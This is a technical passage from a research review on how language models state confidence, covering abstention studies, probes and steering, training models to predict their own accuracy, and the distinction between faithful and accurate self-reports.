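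Kumaran recognizes this problem and compares two accounts. In the first, stated confidence is a signal about truth plus noise. In the second, it also contains a separate component for commitment, unrelated to correctness. Under both accounts, the model abstains when its stated confidence falls below a threshold.

To tell the accounts apart, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence $C$ from token-probability confidence $T$, and kept what the line left unexplained:

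$$e = C - (a + bT)$$

Token probability stands in for the model's evidence about the truth because it best predicted correctness in these four models. Kumaran reasons that under the first account, the residual $e$ is only noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. Under the second, it should predict abstention but not correctness. For the labelled ratings, the residual predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance.

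This does not settle the question, because the prediction attributed to the first account does not follow from it. If the model abstains when its noisy confidence is too low, the noise affects whether it abstains. An answer that deserves 60 percent confidence but gets 40 because of noise will fall below a threshold of 50. The residual would then predict abstention without predicting correctness, which is the result Kumaran takes as support for the second account. The two accounts are mathematically the same, because each adds something unrelated to correctness to a signal about truth, then compares the total with a threshold.

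Kumaran also points out that the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5 in several combinations, meaning that wrong answers tended to have higher residuals. The subtraction can produce this pattern, but an additional signal about truth should not. In an extreme case, which Kumaran treats as uninformative, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for almost 99 percent of its answers to the science questions. When $C$ is the same for every answer, $e$ ranks the answers in reverse order of token probability. The residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.215, close to the 0.21 that would result from reversing the token-probability ranking, which had an AUROC of 0.79. The labelled ratings have a milder form of this problem, because many answers share a label.

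The residual analysis rules out chance errors in writing the ratings as the explanation. The ratings and decisions came from separate requests, without random sampling, so such an error would not have carried over to the decision. The residual must therefore reflect a consistent response to the question and answer that affects both. Readiness to commit and a mistaken belief about correctness would both fit. For example, a model that overestimates its accuracy on questions about famous people would rate those answers too high and also be too willing to give them.

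The residual is also not unique in predicting abstention. When Kumaran reversed the analysis and removed the labelled ratings from token probability, what remained predicted abstention about as well (a median AUROC of 0.63). Unlike the residual, it also predicted correctness, at 0.69.

### Reasoning models and the state after an answer

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four models that reason in text before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 235B with its reasoning turned on. They answered the same two sets of questions and two harder sets. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. In all seven combinations where token probabilities were available, the gap was larger for stated confidence than for token probabilities.

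In these models, though, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations. For gpt-oss-120b on the science questions, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 and abstention with an AUROC of 0.96. Ratings can therefore be fairly informative even when the gap is large. The models also had access to their earlier reasoning both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to give it, so any doubts in that reasoning could have influenced both.

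A model could be willing to answer far more often than its accuracy justified. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with free-form answers, Qwen3 235B was right about 9 percent of the time but abstained on only 25 percent of questions.

Kumaran trained probes on the hidden state of the two Gemma models just after the answer, before the models had seen the abstention prompt. Earlier experiments had found that confidence is stored at this point. For Gemma 4, one probe predicted the later abstention decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. The figures for Gemma 3 were 0.95 and 0.64.

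These results show that the model's decision is largely predictable before it faces the choice. They are weaker evidence that the hidden state represents commitment rather than an estimate of truth. The decision depends only on the model's own computation, while correctness also depends on facts the model may never have learned, so hidden states should usually predict the decision better than they predict correctness. Kumaran also reports that the two probe directions are nearly perpendicular, but as with Miao and Ungar's probes, this is common in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

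The steering test used Gemma 4. Kumaran computed a direction from high and low ratings, as in the earlier steering experiments, then removed the part it shared with a similar direction for token probability. The remainder was added at the end of the abstention prompt. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more, while steering toward high confidence made it abstain only somewhat less, perhaps because its abstention rate was already low, at about 15 percent.

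Stated confidence and abstention therefore seem to share a cause in Gemma 4 that token probability does not capture. But that cause could be an estimate of correctness, since changing such an estimate would also change how often the model abstains. The direction for token probability also affected abstention, even after the part it shared with the direction for stated confidence was removed. In Gemma 3, the two directions were so similar (cosine about 0.80) that Kumaran did not try to separate them.

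### How confidence affects abstention

The June paper builds on *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, March 2026), which tested four models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, first with four options and then with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o answered 63.7 percent correctly when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1 percent.

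Token-probability confidence from the first round predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction further in all four models, although it predicted correctness less well than token probability did. The model's decision to abstain therefore seems to depend on something that stated confidence reflects but token probability does not.

Steering also had a large effect on abstention in the study. Gemma 3 27B abstained 66.5 percent of the time when steered most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0 percent when steered most strongly toward high confidence. Some of this effect follows from how the researchers chose the steering direction. They contrasted answers by the probability of the best option minus the probability of abstaining, so the direction already contained information about abstention.

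In another test, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. With a threshold of 46 percent, GPT-4o still abstained about half the time when its token-probability confidence was 80 percent. A model can therefore apply a threshold far from the one it was given, and its readiness to answer is not the same as its confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3's hidden state after it had read the question and options, just before it answered. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token-probability confidence. The probe's information beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention either (0.51). For these questions, there is no sign that the model has a good internal signal that it fails to report.

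The probe was trained on only 1,000 questions and read the hidden state before the model answered. The June probe on Gemma 3 used 2,000 questions and read the state after the answer, but it did only slightly better, at 0.64. SimpleQA questions are obscure, and a model that is mostly guessing may have little information about which guesses are right.

This also weakens the case for the commitment account on those questions. When little in the model predicts correctness, even an honest rating will predict the model's behavior better than it predicts correctness. Gemma 4's answers to the science questions are a better test. Its token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.8, while its labelled ratings reached only 0.63, so the ratings left out information that was available when the model chose its answers.

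Free-form answers show a similar pattern. In their study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B endorsed 98 percent of its right answers to trivia questions and 68 percent of its wrong ones. Stated confidence helped predict which wrong answers the model would endorse, but token probability did not (AUROC 0.481). The model later changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of those it had endorsed.

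The connection between confidence and action may not hold for every kind of decision. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) tested seven models on maximizing a payoff, using tools and interacting with users, and found that they often did not act in line with their estimated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well calibrated but sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. If confidence were a general readiness to act, we would expect the models' actions to match it more closely.

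### The same answer from the model or from a user

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026) found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. The researchers tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, presenting each of the four options once as the model's answer and once as the user's.

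| How the researchers measured confidence | Average increase when the answer appeared as the model's own |
|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is correct | 16 percentage points |
| Stated percentage | 18 percentage points |
| Seven labels from "very low" to "very high" | 27 percentage points |

The effect varied widely. For the labels, it was 46 points in Qwen3 30B and less than 3 in Llama 3.1 70B. It also appeared with school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and free-form factual questions. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed it too, with increases of 8 to 22 points on MMLU.

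Sycophancy alone can't explain this result, because it would have made the models more confident in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in that answer.

They recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating, which lowered the calibration error. But three of every four options on MMLU are wrong, so almost anything that lowered the models' high ratings would have improved calibration on this test. The improvement does not show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

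An earlier paper by Kumaran and others, *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (2026), also found that models were too confident in their initial answers. Yet opposing advice changed their confidence more than supporting advice did, so any commitment they had to an answer was easy to weaken.

The effect of attribution is good evidence that stated confidence depends on more than the content of the question and answer, but the effect could occur without a signal for commitment. A model's own answers are right much more often than a randomly chosen option, so "I gave this answer" is a useful cue to correctness. The experiment made this cue misleading by attributing answers to the model that it often would not have chosen.

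### Where commitment and familiarity make different predictions

The commitment account explains the effect of attribution better than cue familiarity does. The question and answer are worded the same in both versions, so they should be equally familiar, and familiarity alone predicts no change in confidence.

If stated confidence reflects a model's willingness to stand by an answer, it should also fall when a wrong answer would have worse consequences, whereas if it reflects how familiar the question is, it should stay the same. Kumaran's warning about questions without a correct option made some models abstain much more often, but the confidence ratings came from a separate request without the warning. Asking for a rating after a warning about the consequences of errors would test these predictions, provided that the warning didn't also suggest that the answer was likely to be wrong.

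Familiarity explains judgments made before an answer better than commitment does. When a model judges whether it could answer a question, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments, it can't yet be committed to a particular answer. Commitment could at most mean a general willingness to try.

The two accounts could also both be right. Familiarity could make a model more willing to commit to an answer, and that willingness could raise the confidence it states. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities and answers suppress the default refusal, so the decision to answer depends partly on recognition. Hanczakowski and colleagues' participants also answered "don't know" less often when the cues were familiar. Kumaran leaves open which cues a model uses to evaluate its answer, but suggests that one may be how easily the model produced it.

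In Kumaran's results, a probe applied at the end of the question, before Gemma 4 had seen the options, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.68, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53. A cue such as the question's familiarity could produce this pattern, but it would explain only part of the decision to abstain, since the AUROC for abstention rose to 0.94 after the answer.

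Other evidence suggests that confidence depends little on the question itself. In the March study, Gemma 3's hidden state at the end of the question explained almost none of the variation in its stated confidence. A score for how closely each question matched Wikipedia articles also explained little of GPT-4o's abstention. But that score measured similarity of meaning rather than how often the model had encountered a name, and the researchers set it to zero for the 32 percent of questions where their search found no usable article.

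If familiarity does underlie commitment, it is therefore more likely to come from the answer, or from its link with the question, than from the question alone. Ni and colleagues' correlations between token-probability confidence and co-occurrence support this. Kumaran's data could be used to test whether familiarity explains commitment, by looking at the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain. If that part rises with how often the question's subject and the chosen answer appear together in text, and no longer predicts abstention once co-occurrence is controlled for, then readiness to commit would mostly reflect familiarity.

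## What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

Without special training, a model states confidence that depends partly on cues such as familiarity. Researchers can train a model to predict how often it will be right, using its own graded answers as examples. This usually makes its stated confidence more accurate on questions similar to the examples. If the model learned to check its own knowledge, it should also detect its mistakes on new topics, but if it only learned to use a more reliable cue, it would still miss any mistakes that the cue doesn't reveal.

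### Accuracy and consistency as separate quantities

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, from September 2026, has the most direct evidence on this. It uses multiple-choice questions, because a model's probabilities for the options give its accuracy and its answer consistency without repeated sampling. Accuracy on a question $q$ is the probability the model gives to the correct option $a^*$:

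$$\text{Acc}(q) = p(a^* \mid q)$$

Consistency depends on how concentrated the probabilities $p_i$ are over the $M$ options:

$$\text{Con}(q) = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i$$

The formula gives 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability. It doesn't include which option is correct, so if a model puts 95 percent on one of four options and splits the rest evenly, the result is the same whether that option is right or wrong.

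| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on the correct option | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 95% on a wrong option | 0.017 | 0.82 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

Consistency is the same whether the model's preferred option is right or wrong. If such strong preferences are right four times in five, average accuracy on these questions is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.017, or 0.76. The best prediction from consistency alone is therefore 0.76 for every question, which is somewhat too low when the preferred option is right (0.95) and far too high when it is wrong (0.017).

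### Training on some topics and testing on others

The researchers trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on academic questions, medical exam questions and computer-generated arithmetic. They held out whole topics for testing. Models trained on medical subjects such as surgery and pharmacology had to predict their accuracy in ophthalmology, physiology and skin conditions. The training and test topics were much more alike in arithmetic, where models trained on addition, subtraction and harder multiplication were tested on multiplication by a one-digit number.

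Each model received a question and its answer options and predicted its own accuracy before answering, without any written reasoning. The researchers trained added weights and a linear probe at the end of the network to predict the original model's accuracy. With the added weights in place, the network could no longer answer questions, so it worked more like a second model that predicts the first one's accuracy.

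On the test topics, the average correlation with accuracy rose from 0.04 for the untrained models' stated percentages to 0.73 for the trained probe. The method of reading confidence also changed, so the added weights may explain only part of the increase. Fitting a probe to the unchanged models would have shown how much they explain. The stated percentages may also have been unusually poor, because the chat models received the questions as plain text instead of in their usual chat format.

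### What the trained confidence follows

In medicine, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and at 0.81 with its accuracy. In arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The other models mostly showed the same pattern. On average, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on the academic and medical questions, and 0.27 higher in arithmetic.

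The higher correlation with consistency does not prove that the models rely on it. Consistency, like the abstentions in Kumaran's study, depends only on the model, so it should be easier than accuracy to predict from hidden states.

The pattern of mistakes is stronger evidence. In medicine, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence was about right when its accuracy was high, but far too high on many questions where its accuracy was near zero. The confidence never fell below 25 percent, although accuracy often did. A prediction based on consistency would have the same lower limit. If a model has no preference among four options, its accuracy is 25 percent, and a stronger preference usually means that it is more likely to be right. Accuracy falls below 25 percent only when the model prefers a wrong option, and consistency can't be used to detect this.

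When models were trained on academic or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency even on arithmetic. When they were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed consistency on the academic and medical questions. Arithmetic as a subject therefore does not explain the difference. The researchers conclude that trained confidence follows accuracy only on questions similar to the training questions.

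They also measured how far each test question was in meaning from the nearest training questions. The further away it was, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Much of this trend could come from arithmetic, where the test and training questions are unusually similar. When they repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle of the network, confidence on arithmetic questions no longer followed accuracy much better than it followed consistency, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07.

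Early in training, the models' confidence on academic and medical questions also followed consistency, on both training and test topics. After more passes through the training questions, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on those questions but still followed consistency on the test topics. The models had apparently memorized which training questions they got wrong without learning a rule that worked on other topics.

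The researchers compare following consistency to first-person knowledge, because a model can detect how concentrated its own answers are on any question. They compare following accuracy to third-person knowledge, because an outside observer could also learn from a record of results that a model is good at a certain kind of arithmetic. Another possible explanation for the arithmetic result is that the added weights learned enough arithmetic from the training set's 108,000 arithmetic questions to detect when the original model preferred a wrong option.

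### Why reliable errors remain hard to detect

The training examples included many questions that a model reliably got wrong, with target confidence near zero, so training rewarded the models for detecting such errors. But on a new topic, a firmly held false belief may produce hidden states much like those of a true one, as Cheang and colleagues found for errors based on real associations. The researchers note that models can learn such beliefs from false claims in their training text. More graded examples from other topics would not help a model detect them.

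Trained confidence still followed consistency when the probe was placed in the middle of the network instead of at the end. In medicine, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence from the middle probe had a correlation of 0.88 with consistency and 0.76 with accuracy. This makes it unlikely that the probe at the end, where the answer probabilities form, simply copied how concentrated those probabilities were. However, the middle layers may already contain information about which option the model prefers.

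People make a similar mistake when they are most confident in popular wrong answers, as Koriat's consensuality principle describes. The researchers also cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, in which people's confidence in perceptual judgments followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. The parallel is inexact because popularity is agreement between people, while consistency is agreement among one model's answers. The two would coincide if people shared many of the same associations, because the most popular answer would then also be the one each person would usually give.

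### Training the stated number

The September study trained a probe. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, instead trained two larger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, to state their confidence. They sampled several answers to each question and measured what share matched the most common one. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained the model to state that frequency with a little noise added. A model that always gave the same wrong answer to a question was therefore trained to state high confidence in it.

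After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia, its stated confidence became much more accurate on new questions of the same kinds. In mathematics, for example, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77. The gains were smaller on three sets of questions from other areas.

| Test questions | AUROC before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.10, 0.18 |
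| Medical reasoning | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.23, 0.18 |
| Legal reasoning | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.33, 0.20 |

Calibration worsened only on the questions about common misconceptions, where a model is especially likely to give the same wrong answer every time. One would expect this if stated confidence follows the consistency of the model's answers. But the change was not statistically significant, and ECE alone does not show whether stated confidence had become too high or too low.

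Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to compare two questions and choose the one they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on this task did not improve GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on the new areas, and training on stated confidence did not reliably improve the comparisons. Training on both tasks together gave the model's stated confidence an AUROC of 0.76 across the three areas, compared with 0.73 after training on stated confidence alone.

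The results suggest that each kind of training taught the model to turn an internal signal into one kind of reply. If training had improved a general sense of what the model knows, practice at either task should have helped with the other. However, the signal may have improved without the model learning to use it in the other task.

Steyvers and colleagues say that the comparisons matched consistency better than correctness, but their figures are mixed. On the misconceptions set, after training on comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini chose the question with more consistent answers 68 percent of the time and the correctly answered question 56 percent of the time. On medical questions, the figures were 75 and 80 percent.

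### A failed plan and a later success

Cacioli preregistered a plan to train the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, which was almost always at the top of the scale. The plan was to sample ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a confidence target for each question based on how many answers were correct, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. Cacioli calls this measure self-consistency, but it is closer to accuracy, because ten identical wrong answers give a target of 5 percent.

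The plan limited training to the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Of these, 963 had the maximum target, 95, so the model could do well by writing that number almost every time. The training failed, and AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

Cacioli then departed from the plan and restored the other 893 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. With the same targets in random order, AUROC was only 0.501, so practice with the format does not explain the improvement. The model had learned to write either 5 or 95 nearly every time. Its answers were correct 77 percent of the time when it wrote 95 and 22 percent when it wrote 5.

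The improvement shows that a model needs examples of low confidence to learn when to express it. It is weaker evidence that the model gained new information about its own errors. The original model's hidden states already contained such information, so the training may only have taught the model to use some of it when stating its confidence. On academic questions, which the training did not cover, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The result also comes from a single training run. The training changed the model's answers as well as its confidence, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2 to 49.7 percent.

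### A test with invented facts

Park, Meyerson and colleagues tried to rule out cue familiarity as the source of the improvement in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026). They asked models trivia questions and, in a separate prompt, whether they knew the answer. They then made many slightly altered copies of each model and repeatedly shifted its weights toward the copies that answered correctly and whose "yes" or "no" matched whether they were right.

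They scored the yes-or-no replies with a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right})\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong})\big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. If a model replies "yes" for 80 percent of the questions it gets right and 50 percent of those it gets wrong, $d'$ is 0.84. Whenever the two percentages are equal, $d'$ is 0.

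In Qwen2.5-1.5B, $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.93. Part of this rise probably came from using a signal the model already had. The probability it gave to "yes" had an AUROC of 0.67 before training and 0.75 after. If the underlying scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, the first figure corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.63, so the original yes-or-no replies left out much of the available information.

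The improvement carried over to three other sets of factual questions and, to a lesser extent, to questions in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. In Spanish, $d'$ rose from 0.49 to 0.63. A cue such as answer consistency could explain the gains in other languages, since it would be available in any language, but a habit tied to particular English phrases would not.

To test the role of familiarity, Park and colleagues taught the same model half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, which raised its accuracy on the whole set from 1 to 52 percent. They then gave it the usual judgment training on ordinary trivia. For the invented events, $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had never practiced judging what it knew about them. They conclude that the judgment depends on the model's knowledge rather than on familiar terms.

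The experiment rules out familiarity from the model's original training. But when the model studied a question with its answer, it also became familiar with the question's wording and names, so a model that relied entirely on familiarity could have improved in the same way. A better test would make some invented events just as familiar without teaching the model the answers, as Schwartz and Metcalfe did with their primed cues.

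Park and colleagues also show that calibration can improve greatly while discrimination improves little. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with an existing calibration method, ECE fell from 0.733 to 0.021, but AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.64.

### Predicting confidence before the answer exists

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained predictors on the hidden states of five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, without changing the models or their outputs. One probe used the hidden state after the model had answered to estimate whether the answer was correct. Kale then trained a second predictor to match that estimate using only the hidden state from before the answer.

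On factual questions, the AUROC was 0.696 for an ordinary probe applied before the answer, 0.731 for the new predictor and 0.756 for the probe applied after the answer. The estimates may be easier to learn from than right-or-wrong grades because they are probabilities.

The predictors also improved calibration on new question sets from the same broad area, such as a third set of factual questions after training on two others. When Kale tested them in a different area, such as mathematics after training on factual questions, they did not consistently outperform ordinary probes. Steyvers and colleagues had more success across areas, but they trained on three kinds of questions together.

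### Self-knowledge or a better cue

Consistency is a fact about the model, so a model that reports it accurately has a kind of self-knowledge. It can report how firmly it prefers an answer, but not whether the answer is correct. The evidence suggests that training mostly teaches models to make better use of cues such as consistency, which is still an improvement over stating 95 percent confidence for nearly everything.

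Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to judge each other's answers as well as their own. Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers. A model trained to predict its own accuracy may likewise improve because it has learned more about the questions rather than about itself.

Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage in a model's own hidden states on factual questions, including in the larger Qwen3-32B. Training could also use this advantage, but no training study described here shows that the gains come from it.

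A direct test would hold consistency fixed. Researchers could take questions on new topics where a model puts at least 90 percent on one option, and measure how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) before and after training. If training had taught the model only to follow consistency, AUROC on these questions would stay close to 0.5. If it rose clearly, and by more than it did for a different model trained on the same grades, training would have taught the model something about its own knowledge that consistency doesn't capture.

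## Getting honest self-assessment from a model

A statement of confidence is *faithful* if it matches the model's internal state and *accurate* if it matches how often the model is right, and it can be one without the other.

| | Accurate | Not accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Internal signals are weak for an obscure name. The model states 20 percent and gets about one in five such questions right. | A strong association leads the model to answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Its internal signals resemble those behind right answers, and it states 90 percent. |
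| Not faithful | Qwen3-14B, which gets about 73 percent of trivia questions right, learns to write 73 after every answer. | Gemma 3 4B rates nearly every trivia answer at the top of the scale. It gets 57 percent right, and a probe can partly tell which. |

The case of Gemma 3 4B is Cacioli's result, and the other three are imagined.

The model in the Obama case is not lying. Lying would require it to state high confidence in an answer it registers as doubtful, and little in its hidden states marks this answer as doubtful. Training it to be more sincere would therefore not fix the error. The model that always writes 73 is perfectly calibrated on trivia, even though the number does not depend on anything about its answer. On harder questions, it would still write 73 and be far too confident.

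Researchers can test accuracy by grading answers. Testing faithfulness is harder, because it requires changing the internal state and checking whether the report changes with it. The Google DeepMind researchers did this by moving a hidden state from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, and the rating fell. If the model had simply learned to write 73 every time, its rating would not have changed. Agreement with a probe is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since the model may never use the information the probe detects.

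### Changing how and when one asks

The cheapest change is to the request itself. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 2 and a pass earned nothing. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

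$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above two thirds. A model that is really 90 percent confident should therefore always answer. On the 0–100 scale, 87 percent of the replies were 90 or higher, but the models passed on 26.8 percent of those questions. If they understood the scoring, the number and the decision can't both be faithful to the same estimate.

Even a small change in wording can matter. Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers with right ones and measured the fall in $L$, the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. $L$ fell by an average of 10.6 when they asked how certain the model was that the answer was correct, but by only 3.4 when they asked how likely the answer was to be accurate.

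A model has more information for judging its answer after giving it than before, but the gain in calibration can be small. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate their chance of success from 0 to 1 before and after solving each problem. In one detailed set of results, expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) was 0.132 for the early rating and 0.112 for the late one. This check used only 100 problems, too few for such a small difference to mean much. A classifier that combined the two ratings had an ECE of 0.087, but unlike the ratings alone, it had been trained on graded answers.

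The ratings were still useful for deciding which problems to retry. Cao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 retry a problem whenever a classifier predicted from its ratings that it had failed, and then choose among its attempts. Accuracy on 1,859 problems rose from 48.3 to 56.9 percent, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four attempts at every problem and combining them, without ratings, reached 53.7 percent and cost almost twice as much. Part of the gain may come from the reasons for doubt that the model saw when it retried. The ratings were less useful for choosing among attempts at the same problem, because they hardly varied and did not reliably identify the best one, so Cao and colleagues hid them from the model at that stage.

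Another approach tests self-knowledge through a model's decisions rather than its self-reports. In the experiments in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a model either answers a question or delegates it to a teammate whose record it has seen. By delegating, eight of 11 models improved on their ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short-answer factual questions. Several of the unsuccessful models succeeded when given answer options for the factual questions, and most models did worse on the science questions without options.

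The format seems to have mainly changed how readily the models answered. The correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether it had earlier answered the question correctly varied much less between formats. That correlation never exceeded 0.32, and some of it could come from surface cues such as question length. The models were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may do better.

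Miao and Ungar recommend asking a model for its solution and its confidence rating separately, because when they steered stated confidence in replies that contained both, stronger steering also lowered the model's accuracy. With separate requests, though, the model can't use its solution to rate its confidence unless the prompt includes it.

Rewording the prompt can make confidence reports more accurate for a particular model and set of questions, but researchers have to check this against graded answers each time. Rewording does little to show that a report is faithful to the model's internal state. If two wordings give different numbers for the same answer, we can't tell from the numbers which is closer to that state.

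### Steering the number toward a probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar instead tried to correct the number from inside the model, in two stages, by steering it toward their accuracy probe's estimate.

The probe first estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar rescale this estimate using graded answers, then steer the model to state the result as its confidence. To choose how strongly to steer, they try strengths from −2 to 2 on a separate set of questions and record the model's average stated confidence at each one. They then use the strength whose average matches the rescaled estimate. For example, if the rescaled estimate is 30 percent and the model states 30 percent on average at a strength of −0.6, they steer by −0.6 on that question.

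They tested the method on competition mathematics and compared it with SteerConf, an earlier method that asks for confidence under several prompts, from cautious to confident, and combines the replies.

| Model | ECE of the ordinary stated number | ECE with SteerConf | ECE with probe and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

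Steering lowered ECE in all three models by factors of 3.4 to 10.6. SteerConf made Llama's calibration three times worse, which is further evidence that a prompt that helps one model can harm another.

For these figures, Miao and Ungar sampled 50 confidence ratings and 50 solutions per question, then compared the average rating with the share of correct solutions. A user who asks only once would get a noisier rating.

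Miao and Ungar also did not use the probe's graded training answers to rescale the model's ordinary stated confidence, so part of the improvement may come from those answers. ECE can't show that the steered numbers contain more than the model's average accuracy. They probably do, at least for Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy the probe predicted fairly well.

Steering makes the model's stated confidence more accurate. It also makes it more faithful in a limited sense, because the method is designed to match the stated number to an internal reliability signal. But that match depends on an external probe that reads the hidden state and a formula that sets the steering strength. The model itself doesn't use its own reliability estimate any more than before. A developer could get the same information without steering by printing the probe's estimate next to the answer. With either method, the number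 will be too high for errors that probes miss.

### Suppressing the components that inflate confidence

If the main fault is a general push toward high numbers, a correction may not need a separate estimate for every question. Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the components that raised stated confidence in their experiments. In *mean ablation*, they replaced the activity of the top ten components with its average across conversations edited to include the right answer. In *steering*, they subtracted only part of the difference in activity between the original and edited conversations, so some of the variation between questions remained.

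The most striking result came from Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Mean ablation cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, close to perfect calibration. The Brier score, which also depends on discrimination, fell from 0.495 to 0.161.

A constant guess provides a check on what that Brier score means. If a model gets a share $p$ of its answers right and gives every answer the same confidence $c$, then

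$$\text{Brier} = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

A model that always states its own average accuracy has $c = p$, so its ECE is zero and its Brier score is $p(1-p)$.

The scores before the intervention give a rough estimate of $p$. If the unedited model had given every answer the same confidence, $p(1-p)$ would be 0.495 − 0.570² = 0.170, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 22 percent. This is only approximate because the model's confidence did vary somewhat. Ignoring the questions and writing "20" every time would give a Brier score of 0.160 at 20 percent accuracy and 0.172 at 22 percent, so the 0.161 after ablation is about what that strategy would achieve.

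Mean ablation seems to have removed most of the model's overconfidence but left little ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Steering at half strength did better, despite a higher ECE of 0.063. Its Brier score of 0.146 beats the constant guess, so the confidence numbers still contained some information about individual answers. At a slightly higher strength, ECE fell to 0.020 but the Brier score went back up to 0.161, so choosing the strength by ECE alone would lead to the less useful setting.

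The benefit was smaller on multiple-choice questions. The strongest steering shown for Llama cut ECE from 0.171 to 0.074, but the Brier score only fell from 0.265 to 0.242. Always stating 50 percent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.25.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar contrast without editing a model. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28 percent right, rescaled verbal labels had a lower ECE than the agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Always guessing 28 percent would have given a Brier score of about 0.202, so the labels contained some information, but their ECE was low mostly because they stayed close to the average accuracy.

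Ordinary rescaling can also match the calibration that Zhao and colleagues got by editing the network. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to accuracy, reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. For Qwen2.5-3B on questions from Google searches, it reached 0.016, compared with 0.103 for the best steering. Zhao and colleagues present their interventions as evidence about the mechanism rather than as a better way to calibrate, and the interventions are more convincing as evidence.

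The intervention makes the model's stated confidence more accurate only in the sense that it is better calibrated. The effect on faithfulness depends on how strong the intervention is. If the components add a bias to a graded assessment made earlier in the network, removing only the bias would make the stated confidence reflect that assessment more closely, which fits the result at half strength. Replacing the components' activity entirely leaves a stated confidence that depends little on the question, so it can't be a faithful report of how confident the model is in a particular answer.

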